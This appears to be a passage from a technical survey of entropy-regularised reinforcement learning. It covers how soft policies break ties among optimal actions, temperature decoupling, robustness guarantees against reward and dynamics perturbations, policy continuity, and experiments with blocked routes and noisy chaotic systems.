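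Entropy in the loss is the only method that approaches an even split in both versions of the tree. Its imbalance comes from later mistakes, which become exponentially rare as the temperature falls, so their effect goes to zero even after division by the temperature. The modified soft actor-critic that Yu and colleagues tested, which keeps entropy out of the value estimates, in principle settles at the same point. This assumes exact training with enough time to settle at each temperature.

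### Why a lower temperature does not restore the balance

One might expect the preference for later options to disappear as the entropy bonus becomes negligible. The bonus does shrink, but the policy becomes more sensitive to small differences at the same rate. For small α, the soft value of a best action a is approximately

optimal ordinary value + α h(a),

where h(a) is the largest discounted amount of future entropy the agent can collect while still taking only best actions. Two tied actions have the same first term. Dividing their difference by α leaves h(a) − h(b), so the ratio of their probabilities approaches exp(h(a) − h(b)). The split is even in the limit only if both actions leave equally valuable room for randomness.

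Jhaveri and colleagues argue that, with a KL penalty, the error in the soft values is proportional to the temperature, but calculating log-probabilities divides that error by the temperature, so an effect of fixed size can remain. For problems with finitely many states and actions, and at least one optimal policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference, they prove that the standard method's state-and-action frequencies converge as the temperature falls to zero. The limit is the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the reference, averaged over the states the policy visits. They note that this limit depends on how actions lead from state to state, so two problems with identical optimal action values can have very different limits.

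*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for an entropy bonus. As the temperature goes to zero, the policy approaches the unique optimal policy with the largest entropy averaged over visited states. The proof assumes that every state has a positive chance of being the starting state, and that the agent keeps visiting every state under any policy. In the first tree, favouring the right branch raises this average because it leads to a second random choice. An even split at the first fork gives a total entropy of 1.386 nats over the episode, and the 0.8 to 0.2 split gives 1.609.

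Zeng and colleagues study a designer who sets the rewards for a learning agent. They needed to know which optimal policy the method selects because the designer's own goal may depend on how the agent breaks ties, even when the agent's return does not.

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) shows that the reward lost to regularisation shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ/α) as α decreases, where Δ is a positive number that depends on the problem. Earlier general bounds guaranteed only that the loss was at most proportional to α. A policy can thus earn almost the maximum reward and still divide probability very unevenly between tied actions. In the first tree, the policy loses no reward but splits probability four to one.

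### A three-state test

Jhaveri and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a problem with three states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a uniform reference policy. They trained agents with standard and modified versions of soft Q-learning at falling temperatures. The two policies agreed in two of the states. In the third, where both actions are optimal, the modified method approached an even split between the actions, while the standard method settled on one.

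An exact solution cannot collapse completely in this problem. With two actions, the KL divergence from a uniform reference lies between 0 and log 2 at each step. Counted from the next step onwards and discounted, the total is at most

0.9 / (1 − 0.9) × log 2 = 9 log 2,

or about 6.24. The soft values of two tied actions can differ by at most 6.24 times the temperature, so their log-odds cannot exceed 6.24. That is a ratio of 2⁹, or 512 to 1, and a probability of 0.998.

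A three-state problem approaches this bound. One action leads to a state the agent never leaves, where both actions are best, so choosing evenly there adds no KL penalty. The other leads to a state the agent never leaves, where only one action is best, so the agent incurs a KL penalty of nearly log 2 at every later step. The bound grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. On a graph, a probability of 0.998 looks the same as 1, and learned values can push the probability further because estimation errors in soft Q-learning have a larger effect at lower temperatures. The reported collapse is therefore good evidence of a severe imbalance, but "collapse" overstates the imbalance at the exact optimum, which still gives both actions some probability.

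### Learning at one temperature and acting at another

The modified method uses two temperatures, a technique that Jhaveri and colleagues call the temperature decoupling gambit. The agent learns soft action values at a temperature σ and then acts on them at a higher temperature τ:

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) × exp(Q_σ(s, a)/τ).

As both temperatures go to zero, σ must shrink faster than τ, so that σ/τ also goes to zero. The experiments use σ = τ².

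The first tree shows why this works. The entropy bonus gives right an advantage of σ log 4 in soft value. The agent divides that advantage by τ rather than σ, so the ratio of right to left is 4^(σ/τ) instead of 4. In the three-state problem, the ratio likewise changes from 512 to 512^(σ/τ).

| Acting temperature τ | Learning temperature σ | Right in the first tree | Favoured action when the standard ratio is 512 |
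|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.535 | 0.651 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.503 | 0.516 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.500 | 0.502 |

Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the decoupled policy converges in every state to the optimality-filtered reference, which is an even choice among the best actions if the reference policy is uniform. The proof first bounds the error in the learned values by a multiple of σ. It then applies the earlier bound on how far value errors can shift a softmax policy, and here that bound depends on σ/τ. If σ equals τ, this ratio stays at 1, so the bound does not prove convergence.

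The theorem assumes that, in every state and at every temperature, the reference policy gives at least some fixed positive probability to the actions with the highest soft value. With a finite set of actions, this holds if the reference always gives every action at least a fixed minimum probability. The assumption is harder to satisfy with continuous actions. For example, if exactly one steering angle is best, a uniform reference gives that angle probability zero, so the theorem doesn't apply.

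In a related example with continuous actions, an agent chooses a number between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of 1 only for choosing exactly 0.5. A uniform reference has zero probability of drawing 0.5, so an agent trained with a KL penalty towards it earns no reward at any temperature. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore measure success against the best value attainable with actions the reference can sample. That value equals the ordinary optimum when action values vary continuously with the action.

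The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. It guarantees an even split eventually, but a practitioner can't use it to find which temperatures would bring the split within, for example, 1% of even. Jhaveri and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave the use of decoupling in larger algorithms to future work.

The drawback of decoupling, at any positive temperature, is that the agent learns values as if its later choices will be precise but then makes those choices with more noise. In the second tree, which has one good later action, the learned values of left and right are almost identical when τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.04, so the agent splits evenly between them. But it still picks a wrong later action 2% of the time, which makes right slightly worse. With entropy in the loss, the learned values would have reflected these mistakes.

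Jhaveri and colleagues also tested a problem where two tied actions carry different risks. One always gives a return of 2, while the other gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. They lowered the acting temperature in stages and estimated the full distribution of returns. The estimates settled on different distributions with and without decoupling, and the decoupled ones matched an even choice between the best actions. Decoupling also made the estimates more stable in lower-precision arithmetic, though it did not remove rounding problems. An even choice makes the distribution of returns predictable, but it gives the risky action the same probability as the safe one.

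### Which policy training selects without an entropy term

Natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities. For a softmax policy with exact values, each update multiplies every action's probability by exp(η Q^π(s, a)), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When there is only one decision, tied actions have the same multiplier, so their ratio never changes, whereas the ordinary policy gradient widens an initial gap between them.

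Later decisions can create an imbalance even from an even start. Take the second tree again, with uniform choices at first. The agent finds the one good later action a quarter of the time, so right is worth only 0.25. Left is worth 1 and gains probability. As the later choice improves, the value of right climbs towards 1 and the gap closes, but left keeps the lead it has built up. With very small steps, and with t as the step size times the number of steps, the gap in value at time t is

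3 / (exp(t) + 3).

This adds up to log 4 over the whole run, so left ends up four times as likely as right (0.8 against 0.2), even though the two actions are exactly tied by then.

This matches the bottom row of the earlier table, and Müller and Cayci prove that the match holds in general, assuming every state has some chance of being visited. In the small-step limit, natural policy gradient without an entropy term has exactly the same policy at time t as the optimum under a KL penalty of weight 1/t towards the starting policy. Its final policy is the optimal policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence, averaged over visited states. Training to convergence from a uniform policy therefore breaks ties in the same way as a vanishing KL penalty, and any unevenness in the starting policy affects the final policy.

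Practical updates have a finite size. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, study a wider family of methods that balance higher value against distance from the current policy. They prove that if the distance comes from a sum of separate terms for each action, these methods settle on a single optimal policy at any constant step size, even when several policies are optimal. Convergence of the values alone would not guarantee this, since the policy could keep drifting among equally good alternatives. *Does Policy Mirror Descent Converge in Policy with Non-Decomposable Mirror Maps?* (2026) gives a counterexample for distances that don't separate in this way.

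The choice of distance also affects the final policy. Suppose a single decision has three actions with values 1, 1 and 0.9, and training starts from the probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Natural policy gradient preserves the ratio between the tied actions' probabilities and ends at (0.571, 0.429, 0). Projected Q-ascent, which belongs to Li and Wei's family of methods and uses ordinary squared distance, preserves the difference instead and ends at (0.55, 0.45, 0). Both final policies are optimal, but neither method corrects the initial imbalance.

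*Actor-critic* methods, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, can also favour randomness without an explicit entropy bonus. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) proves this for problems and policies with a linear structure and finitely many states and actions. Explicit regularisation is therefore unnecessary in this setting, though the analysis does not show that leaving it out is better.

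In *Homotopic Policy Mirror Descent*, Li, Zhao and Lan (2022) gradually reduce an explicit regularisation term during training. They prove that in finite problems the policy converges to the optimal policy with maximal entropy in every state, which chooses evenly among the best actions. Jhaveri and colleagues' result for more general state spaces came three years later.

### Even in each state or over the long run

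Choosing evenly can mean splitting probability equally among the best actions in each state, or making the whole sequence of actions as random as possible. In the first tree, the first rule gives the left action a probability of one-half and each of the four paths on the right one-eighth. The second gives each of the five paths one-fifth.

The per-state rule is easier to predict because it depends only on which actions are best and on the reference policy, so adding more good options later in the tree doesn't change the first choice. It also lets a designer discourage an action without forbidding it, which Jhaveri and colleagues suggest doing by giving the action a low probability in the reference policy. Under decoupling, the agent then rarely takes that action when equally good alternatives have a higher reference probability, but can still take it when it is the only way to reach the best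 return.

The standard method does not guarantee this. Suppose the reference gives the undesirable action a probability of 1%, and later choices multiply its odds by 512, as in the earlier example. Its odds are then 512 × 0.01/0.99, so the agent takes it 84% of the time.

The long-run rule suits tasks that call for a variety of complete solutions. In the first tree, two independent episodes follow different paths 80% of the time under the long-run rule and 69% under the per-state rule. But if the four paths on the right are trivial variations of each other, the long-run rule puts 80% of its probability on effectively one solution. A preference for states with many options can also reduce performance in control tasks.

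The two rules also protect against different faults. If a fault blocks one complete path, it stops at most 50% of episodes under the per-state rule and at most 20% under the long-run rule. If it blocks a whole branch at the first fork, it stops at most 50% under the per-state rule and at most 80% under the long-run rule.

A designer can also reward an even spread over states. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, analyse an undiscounted objective that adds separate bonuses for rare actions and rare states. When both bonuses have positive weight, the best policy is a unique softmax in every state it visits. In states it never visits, any choice of actions scores equally well, because those states have no weight in the long-run average. The discounted soft Bellman equation does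 determine the choice in such states, but it does so from their true soft values, which an agent that has never visited them has had no chance to learn.

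## Theory of robustness: what has been proved about changed rewards and dynamics

Adding an entropy bonus is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who alters the rewards after seeing the policy. The best policy against this adversary splits probability evenly between two tied actions, whereas any split is equally good when only reward counts. The adversary can alter the rewards only within a budget, and the usual form of that budget excludes the fault that motivates the argument, in which one route closes and nothing else changes.

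### The game against an adversary

Robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over a robust set, which is a specified collection of altered rewards or dynamics. The agent commits to a policy, and an adversary then picks the member of the set that lowers the agent's return most. Solving this game directly can take a lot of computation. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, note that the problem can be NP-hard unless the adversary's options in one state are independent of its choices in the others. A standard algorithm that solved the game as a by-product would therefore be useful.

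Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, argue that algorithms with entropy in the reward do this. Their first theorem concerns altered rewards, at temperature 1. Write Δ(s, a) for the amount by which the adversary cuts the reward of action a in state s, with a negative Δ for a rise. The adversary must keep

E[ Σ log Σ exp(Δ(s, a)) ] ≤ ε,

where the outer sum runs over the steps of an episode, the inner sum over all available actions, and the expectation over the states the policy visits. The theorem equates the policy's worst return within this set to its ordinary maximum-entropy score, reward plus entropy.

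The budget is an average over visited states, so the adversary can concentrate its changes where the policy goes most often. Because of the exponential, large cuts to an action's reward use up much of the budget, while even an unlimited rise lowers the inner sum by only 1, the amount an unchanged action contributes.

### Two tied actions

Take one decision between two actions that both have a reward of 1, and set the budget at log 2, or 0.693. Leaving both rewards alone uses exactly this much, so the original reward belongs to the set. The constraint is

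exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) ≤ 2.

To cut one reward, the adversary has to raise the other. A cut of 0.6 uses 1.82 of the 2 allowed, leaving 0.18, so the other reward must rise by at least 1.73. As the cut approaches 0.693, the required rise grows without limit.

A policy that always takes the first action can therefore lose up to 0.69, but an even split can't lose anything. Its loss is the average of the two cuts. The exponential of that average is no larger than the average of the cuts' exponentials, which is at most 1, so the average cut can't be positive.

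| Probabilities | Expected reward, unaltered | Worst altered rewards | Expected reward, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.307 and unlimited | 0.307 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.412 and 2.609 | 0.632 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

(In the first row the adversary can come as close to 0.307 as it likes without reaching it.)

The protection depends on the agent sampling its action from the policy, and on the adversary moving before it does. A program that trains an evenly split policy but always takes the most probable action at test time loses this protection, and the first row applies instead.

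### The general formula and its missing constant

For n actions and any temperature α, let the budget be α log Σ exp(Δ_a/α) ≤ ε. Write S for the sum of exponentials and q_a = exp(Δ_a/α)/S. The q_a are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and Δ_a = α log q_a + α log S. The policy's expected loss is then

Σ π_a Δ_a = α log S + α Σ π_a log q_a ≤ ε − αH(π).

The inequality holds because Σ π_a log q_a is largest when q equals π. The adversary reaches this limit by setting Δ_a = α log π_a + ε, which gives

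worst-case reward = Σ π_a r_a + αH(π) − ε.

The final ε is the same for every policy, so the policy with the best maximum-entropy score also has the best worst case. But Eysenbach and Levine's theorem states that the worst case exactly equals the maximum-entropy score for a positive ε, while the formula gives equality only when ε = 0. Their proof replaces the budget with a penalty and drops the constant in doing so.

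The rewards that the guarantee covers depend on the constant ε. With ε = 0 and a finite set of two or more actions, every exponential must be below 1, so every altered reward is higher than the original, and the training reward is outside its own robust set. Eysenbach and Levine were surprised to find that, under this definition, a higher temperature makes the set smaller.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, remove both oddities by analysing the KL penalty from a uniform policy instead of the entropy bonus. This amounts to setting ε = α log n. The adversary must then keep the average of exp(Δ_a/α) at or below 1, and the worst-case reward becomes

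Σ π_a r_a − α KL(π ‖ uniform).

The set now includes the original reward, and it grows with the temperature α. When α is near 0, the adversary can barely lower any reward. When α is very high, the adversary can make almost any change that raises the rewards on average.

When actions differ in value, a larger set of alterations comes with a lower guaranteed reward. Eysenbach and Levine use an example with rewards of 2 and 1. At α = 1 the softmax policy takes the better action with probability 0.731, so it earns 1.731 with unaltered rewards and at least 1.620 under any alteration in the corrected set. A policy that always takes the better action earns 2 with unaltered rewards, but 1.307 in the worst case. The softmax policy therefore earns 0.269 less with unaltered rewards and 0.313 more in the worst case. When the actions are tied, splitting evenly between them doesn't reduce the reward earned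 with unaltered rewards.

The entropy bonus and the KL penalty correspond to different games when episodes differ in length or states have different numbers of actions, just as they gave different splits in the earlier tree examples.

### Why a closed route is outside the reward set

Suppose the left action loses an amount d and the right action keeps its reward. With the corrected budget for two actions, the adversary would need

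(exp(d/α) + 1)/2 ≤ 1,

which is false for every positive d at every temperature. The even split loses nothing in the table only because the adversary must compensate for each cut with a rise at least as large.

Brekelmans and colleagues' grid experiment shows the same pattern. The agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for entering water. In the cell to the left of the pill, the worst change to the rewards lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water.

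A bigger budget does allow uncompensated cuts. To allow a cut of 1 to either action at α = 1, ε must be log(e + 1) ≈ 1.313. The worst-case loss is then 1.313 for a deterministic policy and 0.620 for an even split. The difference between them is α log 2 for any budget. At α = 0.1 that is 0.07, but an even split reduces the loss by 0.5 when a fault removes a reward of 1 from the route a deterministic policy takes. At a typical low temperature, the guarantee therefore reflects little of the benefit of splitting evenly.

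The even split also depends on the adversary being able to alter either action equally easily. With reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of a uniform reference, the budget becomes 0.8 exp(Δ₁/α) + 0.2 exp(Δ₂/α) ≤ 1, and the policy that loses nothing on tied actions has probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A designer who knew that the left route failed more often than the right would have good reason to choose an uneven split.

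Eysenbach and Levine also prove a converse, that for any collection of rewards there is a reward function whose maximum-entropy policy is the best worst-case policy for that collection. Their construction sets this reward function to the logarithm of the robust policy's probabilities, so using it requires already knowing the robust policy. They also give an approximation, which reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward on ten small problems, compared with 60% for choosing actions uniformly at random, which ignores the rewards.

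### Altered dynamics and the pessimistic reward

The second theorem keeps the reward and lets the adversary change how actions lead to new states. Let p be the probability of a transition in training and p̃ its altered probability. At each visited state, the adversary's cost is the logarithm of the sum of p/p̃ over all actions and next states. The theorem needs a positive reward r and episodes of T steps, and the agent must train on a different, pessimistic reward:

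r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(next state | state, action).

The proof turns altered dynamics into altered rewards:

1. It rewrites the expected return under p̃ as an average under p, weighting each episode by the product of its ratios p̃/p.
2. It takes logarithms. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the log return is at least the average log reward, plus log T, minus a total cut of log p − log p̃ over the episode.
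3. It applies the reward argument to the pair (action, next state). The entropy of that pair is the policy's entropy plus the entropy of the next state, which is why the latter appears in r̄.

Keeping the constant this time, the result is

worst-case return ≥ T × exp(J − ε),

where J is the maximum-entropy score for r̄ under the training dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine's version omits ε, and a small example contradicts it. Take a one-step task with two actions that both earn 1, chosen evenly, and two equally likely next states. The return is 1 whatever the dynamics (1.69 if one counts the entropy bonus), but the published bound is 4. Even leaving the dynamics alone uses a budget of log 4, and including that ε brings the bound down to 1. The recipe survives, because a fixed ε scales the bound equally for every policy. The published number is not a return that anyone can count on.

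The pessimistic reward narrows the guarantee considerably. Eysenbach and Levine state that the method is "*not* robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". If the environment is equally noisy everywhere, the next-state entropy is constant and can be ignored. Training on r in the usual way then gives a guarantee for the reward exp(T × r), up to a constant factor. With T = 100, a difference of 0.1 in r becomes a factor of about 22,000 in the reward covered by the guarantee. When noise varies between states, the agent needs a model of the dynamics to compute r̄.

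The logarithm also makes the policy very random, because log r has weight 1/T while each step's entropy has weight 1. In a 100-step task, suppose one action earns ten times as much as another at a single step and the choice affects nothing later. The agent takes the better action only 50.6% of the time. If the tenfold difference lasts for all 100 steps, it does so 91% of the time. Eysenbach and Levine stress that their analysis and experiments support robustness only at relatively large entropy coefficients. A typical low-temperature policy uses a much smaller coefficient.

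The set of altered dynamics covered by the theorem can include a route that has become very unreliable, but not one that has closed. In the three-by-three grid, moving left from the start succeeds with probability 1. If a wall makes that move impossible, p̃ is 0 and the ratio p/p̃ is infinite, so the change is outside the set however large the budget. If the move still works once in a hundred attempts, the ratio is 100 and the change uses about 4.6 of the budget.

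Eysenbach and Levine consider a system whose next position is the intended position plus Gaussian noise. An adversary who shifts the position by β and doubles the noise variance incurs a penalty of ½β² plus a constant, while a shift with no extra noise incurs an infinite penalty. The robust set therefore excludes a steady side wind but may include the same wind with added turbulence. They list the mismatch with more conventional robust sets as a limitation and say that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over those sets.

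### Policy entropy and the size of the set

Eysenbach and Levine also prove that the budget ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, and they conclude from this that a larger entropy coefficient produces a larger robust set.

If a policy gains one nat of total entropy without reducing its average log reward, J rises by 1. Under the corrected bound, the adversary's budget can then also rise by 1 without lowering the guaranteed return. Without the extra entropy, each additional nat of budget divides the guaranteed return by e, or about 2.7. Tied actions are the natural place to gain entropy, because spreading probability between them does not reduce reward.

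However, J includes only the total entropy over the episode, so a nat of entropy in a harmless part of the episode raises the bound as much as a nat at a decision point where a fault is likely.

### Related equivalences

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) reach the reward result by a different route and with more general penalties. Their adversary can choose any reward r′ but incurs a penalty for moving away from the original reward r. For the soft actor-critic objective, this penalty depends on the average of exp((r − r′)/α) over actions, in the state where that average is largest. They prove that the best regularised score equals the minimum, over all r′, of the best return available under r′ plus the penalty.

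They also prove that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's chosen reward, but other policies can be optimal for that reward too. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, the worst alteration sets both to 1.620, so every policy is optimal, including one that always takes the first action. The softmax policy is special because the adversary has no better alteration to use against it. Brekelmans and colleagues show that in longer tasks with the KL penalty, the worst alteration also cancels each action's advantage, making all actions equally good.

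A regularised policy can be deterministic and still have such a guarantee. Brekelmans and colleagues consider two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8 under a penalty related to Tsallis entropy. The best policy always takes the first action, and its worst-case reward is 1.05. Robustness is therefore most closely linked to spreading probability across actions when their values are equal or nearly equal.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) starts instead from a robust set of rewards and derives the penalty that reproduces it. Solving the robust problem then takes no more iterations than solving a regularised one. For the KL penalty, the paper's set limits each action's reward separately. Brekelmans and colleagues' set is larger and has a different shape because it allows trade-offs between actions. Both sets give the same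 worst-case value, so an entropy term doesn't have just one correct robust set.

According to the 2023 extension of this work, regularising the policy accounts only for uncertain rewards. Changed dynamics require a second penalty that depends on the value function. For example, suppose an altered environment moves 10% of an action's transition probability from a next state worth 10 to one worth 4. The action's value falls by 0.6 times the discount factor. This loss depends on the difference between the two states' values, so it would be zero if they were worth the same.

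This does not contradict Eysenbach and Levine's second theorem, which gives a lower bound from policy entropy alone, but for a transformed reward and an unusual set. Derman and colleagues prove exact equality for the original reward and more conventional sets, but they need the extra penalty. Their approach better suits someone who expects the dynamics to change and cares about the original reward.

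### Small reward changes at a tie

Entropy regularisation can also limit how much the policy changes when a designer changes the reward slightly and trains again. Suppose two actions are both worth 1.00 and the agent always takes the first. If the second action's value rises to 1.01, the only optimal policy without entropy is to take the second action every time. The probability of the first action drops from 1 to 0, and it would do so after any rise, however small.

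Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that this jump can occur in longer tasks whenever a state has at least two, but finitely many, best actions. The proof adds a small amount δ to the optimal action value of one tied action, then solves the Bellman equation for a reward that produces the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most δ(1 + γ), so an arbitrarily small change in reward can cause the jump.

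Xu also shows that splitting evenly among the best actions doesn't remove the problem. With m tied actions, each has probability 1/m, and the slightest improvement to one raises its probability to 1. The total variation distance between the old and new policies, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions, is (m − 1)/m, or three-quarters for four actions. The decoupled method of the previous section approaches this even policy as its temperatures go to zero, so its limiting policy has the same instability.

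A positive temperature replaces the jump with a slope: at α = 0.1, as in the earlier near-tie example, a gap of 0.01 shifts an even split only to 0.475 and 0.525. For entropy in the reward and a finite set of actions, Xu proves that changing the reward by at most δ everywhere changes the policy in any state by a total variation distance of at most

δ / (2α(1 − γ)).

The proof first shows that soft action values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), and then that the resulting change in the softmax probabilities is at most 1/(2α) times the change in values. The table applies the bound to a case where one of two equal rewards rises by 0.01.

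| Temperature α | Actual change, one decision | Bound, one decision | Bound, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.231 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 5 | 500 |

This distance can't exceed 1, so any larger bound is uninformative. Cutting the temperature tenfold makes the bound ten times weaker, and long horizons weaken it further. With γ = 0.99, the temperature would have to be 5 to guarantee a shift of at most 0.1. The result proves that the policy changes continuously, but the change can be abrupt in practice at the low temperatures that keep an agent close to optimal.

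Without entropy regularisation, the jump in the policy makes little difference to reward. An agent that keeps taking the first action after the second action's reward rises to 1.01 loses only 0.01. Continuity matters more when people care about the behaviour itself. Xu's main concern is language models, whose users read the output directly and whose reward is an imperfect proxy for what those users want. Xu acknowledges the drawback that a softmax policy also gives probability to slightly worse outputs.

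Continuity differs from robustness to an adversary because it compares two policies trained on slightly different rewards, whereas the adversarial theorems concern how badly one trained policy can do. Continuity also does not require an even split. A KL penalty towards a reference policy that gives two equally good actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 also produces a policy that changes smoothly with the reward.

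### Worst cases and averages

Brekelmans and colleagues describe their guarantee as a form of "zero-shot" generalisation, meaning success in a new environment without further training, but they apply the term only to rewards inside the robust set. Eysenbach and Levine distinguish their worst-case problem from generalisation, which researchers usually measure as average performance across new environments.

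The difference matters for tied actions. Return to the closed route in the grid, but suppose that the fault is equally likely to be on either side. If the agent goes left with probability p, its average chance of success is

½ × (1 − p) + ½ × p = ½,

whatever the value of p. The even split improves the worst case, from certain failure to success half the time, and leaves the average unchanged.

If the agent gets three independent tries on the same altered map, an even split succeeds at least once with probability 87.5%. A deterministic policy repeats the same choice, so its average chance stays at 50%. With repeated tries, random choice therefore also raises the average chance of success, because the agent can choose differently after a failure.

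The theorems take the policy's probabilities as given in every state, including those that never appeared in training, and Eysenbach and Levine's budgets count only the states that the policy visits in the training environment. A neural network's probabilities in an unfamiliar state depend on how it extrapolates from familiar ones. It may split evenly between two tied actions in every training state and strongly favour a bad action in a new one without contradicting any of these results.

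## Experiments with disturbed and demanding environments

Agents trained with an entropy bonus often cope better than others when experimenters block a route, move a target or add noise. These experiments do not show that the benefit comes from splitting probability evenly between tied actions, because an entropy bonus also changes how widely an agent explores, which solution its training reaches and how far it keeps from danger. The bonus can also make an agent fail on tasks that demand precise control.

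### A new obstacle on the usual route

The robustness theorems don't cover the case where a route is completely blocked, but Eysenbach and Levine tested it in simulation. They trained two agents to push a puck across a clear table with a robot arm, one with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and the other with 0.00001. They then placed a row of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, between the puck's starting point and the goal, and gave each agent 100 attempts. The agent with the smaller coefficient pushed the puck along the same route every time and nearly always hit the blocks, while the other used many routes and often got the puck past them.

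The baseline in the main text is TD3, which has a deterministic policy. But according to the appendix, both agents ran on the same soft actor-critic code and differed only in the entropy coefficient, which would make the comparison cleaner.

This works even if the agent doesn't notice the blocks, because an attempt succeeds whenever the agent happens to pick an open route. Suppose there are five equally good routes and the most-used one closes. An agent that always took that route now never succeeds, one that took it 60% of the time succeeds in 40% of attempts, and one that spreads its choices evenly succeeds in 80%.

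As with the closed route in the grid, spreading across routes wouldn't raise the average if every route were equally likely to close. Eysenbach and Levine's test favours an agent that spreads, because they put the blocks roughly halfway along the straight line from puck to goal, where a direct push would go. The many routes don't necessarily come from an even choice between separate, equally good actions, since a policy with a single peak can produce them through small random deviations that add up over 100 steps.

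A navigation task tested whether adding noise to actions would work as well as entropy training. The agent had to pass between penalised regions and then cross open space. The entropy-trained policy acted less randomly near the penalised regions and more randomly afterwards, and it often got round a new L-shaped obstacle. The policy trained only on reward always hit the obstacle. Adding Gaussian noise to its actions let it get round, but also pushed it into the penalised regions. Adding the same noise everywhere therefore doesn't explain the benefit in this task, though wider exploration during training still might.

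### Moved targets, changed masses and altered rewards

Eysenbach and Levine tried several other disturbances, most of which did not block a route. In one, they moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. All the agents did well without this disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy coefficient coped with large displacements. An agent that visited more positions in training has had more practice at recovering from unexpected ones. This could explain the result even if the agent did not choose evenly between equally good actions at test time.

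In a peg-insertion task, a search program found the most harmful shift of the hole. With small shifts, agents trained with and without the entropy term succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the entropy-trained agent still succeeded, and beyond that neither did. A button-pressing task used altered observations in which the button appeared to have moved. The agent trained with an entropy coefficient of 10 was more robust than the one trained with 10⁻¹⁰⁰, though the results were averaged over only 10 episodes.

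They also changed the masses of simulated robots and compared soft actor-critic with two methods that train against an adversary. Over five training runs, soft actor-critic with a large entropy coefficient did at least about as well as the adversarial methods. Giving those methods larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration noise mostly made little difference, but with a larger network, one of them did best at high masses on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Choosing evenly between routes is unlikely to explain soft actor-critic's success here, because making a robot heavier doesn't block any route.

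The test of altered rewards is weaker evidence than it looks. It scores each agent on its worst-case reward, r − log π(a|s), whose average is expected reward plus entropy. Entropy-trained agents therefore did best on a score very close to the one they were trained to maximise. The result confirms that the algorithm works as the theory describes, but the experiment doesn't test the agents against an independent disturbance.

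None of these comparisons changes only the split between tied actions. Lowering the entropy coefficient affects all of training. An easy control would be to have the entropy-trained agent always choose its most probable action at test time. If it then hit the blocks as often as the baseline, random choice at test time would be the likely source of the benefit.

### Keeping clear of danger

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) tested the most probable actions of entropy-trained policies under a different disturbance. They added stronger action noise than the agents had experienced in training and checked whether the agents still avoided failure. In a grid with a cliff, a higher temperature moved the agent's most likely path further from the edge, which made the path safer and longer.

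In a state with m safe actions, a policy that never takes an unsafe one can have an entropy of at most log m, so an agent rewarded for entropy gives up some ordinary reward to stay where more actions are safe. Massiani and colleagues add that a large enough finite penalty for failure gives the same most probable actions as forbidding failure, so standard algorithms can learn such policies.

This robustness comes from the agent's preference for states with many good options and doesn't depend on random choice at test time. In the theory for sequences, this preference also makes the agent choose unevenly between equally good actions. Given two equally short routes, one along the cliff and one across open ground, the agent chooses the open one more often, which is safer here. An entropy bonus in the loss would not create this preference.

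### Noisy observations of chaotic systems

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, studied two chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. One was the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection. The other was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes phenomena such as unstable flame fronts. For each system, they trained ten PPO agents under each of five entropy schedules, one of which had no entropy bonus. They trained the agents on exact observations, then added Gaussian noise of three strengths to the observations at test time.

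They measured robustness as the relative rise in cost,

(cost with noise − cost without noise) / cost without noise.

On the Lorenz system, agents trained with stronger entropy regularisation lost less performance to noise, up to the highest setting. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, robustness improved up to an intermediate setting and then declined, most clearly at the highest.

A relative measure can mislead. An agent whose cost rises from 100 to 130 scores 0.30, and one whose cost rises from 200 to 230 scores 0.15. The second agent looks twice as robust, although it does worse in both conditions.

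In every schedule, the entropy coefficient fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, which was 250,000 of a million steps on Lorenz and 500,000 of two million on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. All the agents had the same objective after that, so the early bonus must have caused the differences between them by changing which solution training eventually reached, perhaps through better exploration or a smoother path.

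The form of the policy also makes an even choice among equally good actions an unlikely explanation. Each policy was Gaussian, with the same width in every state, so it could not place separate peaks on two good actions or become more random only where actions tied.

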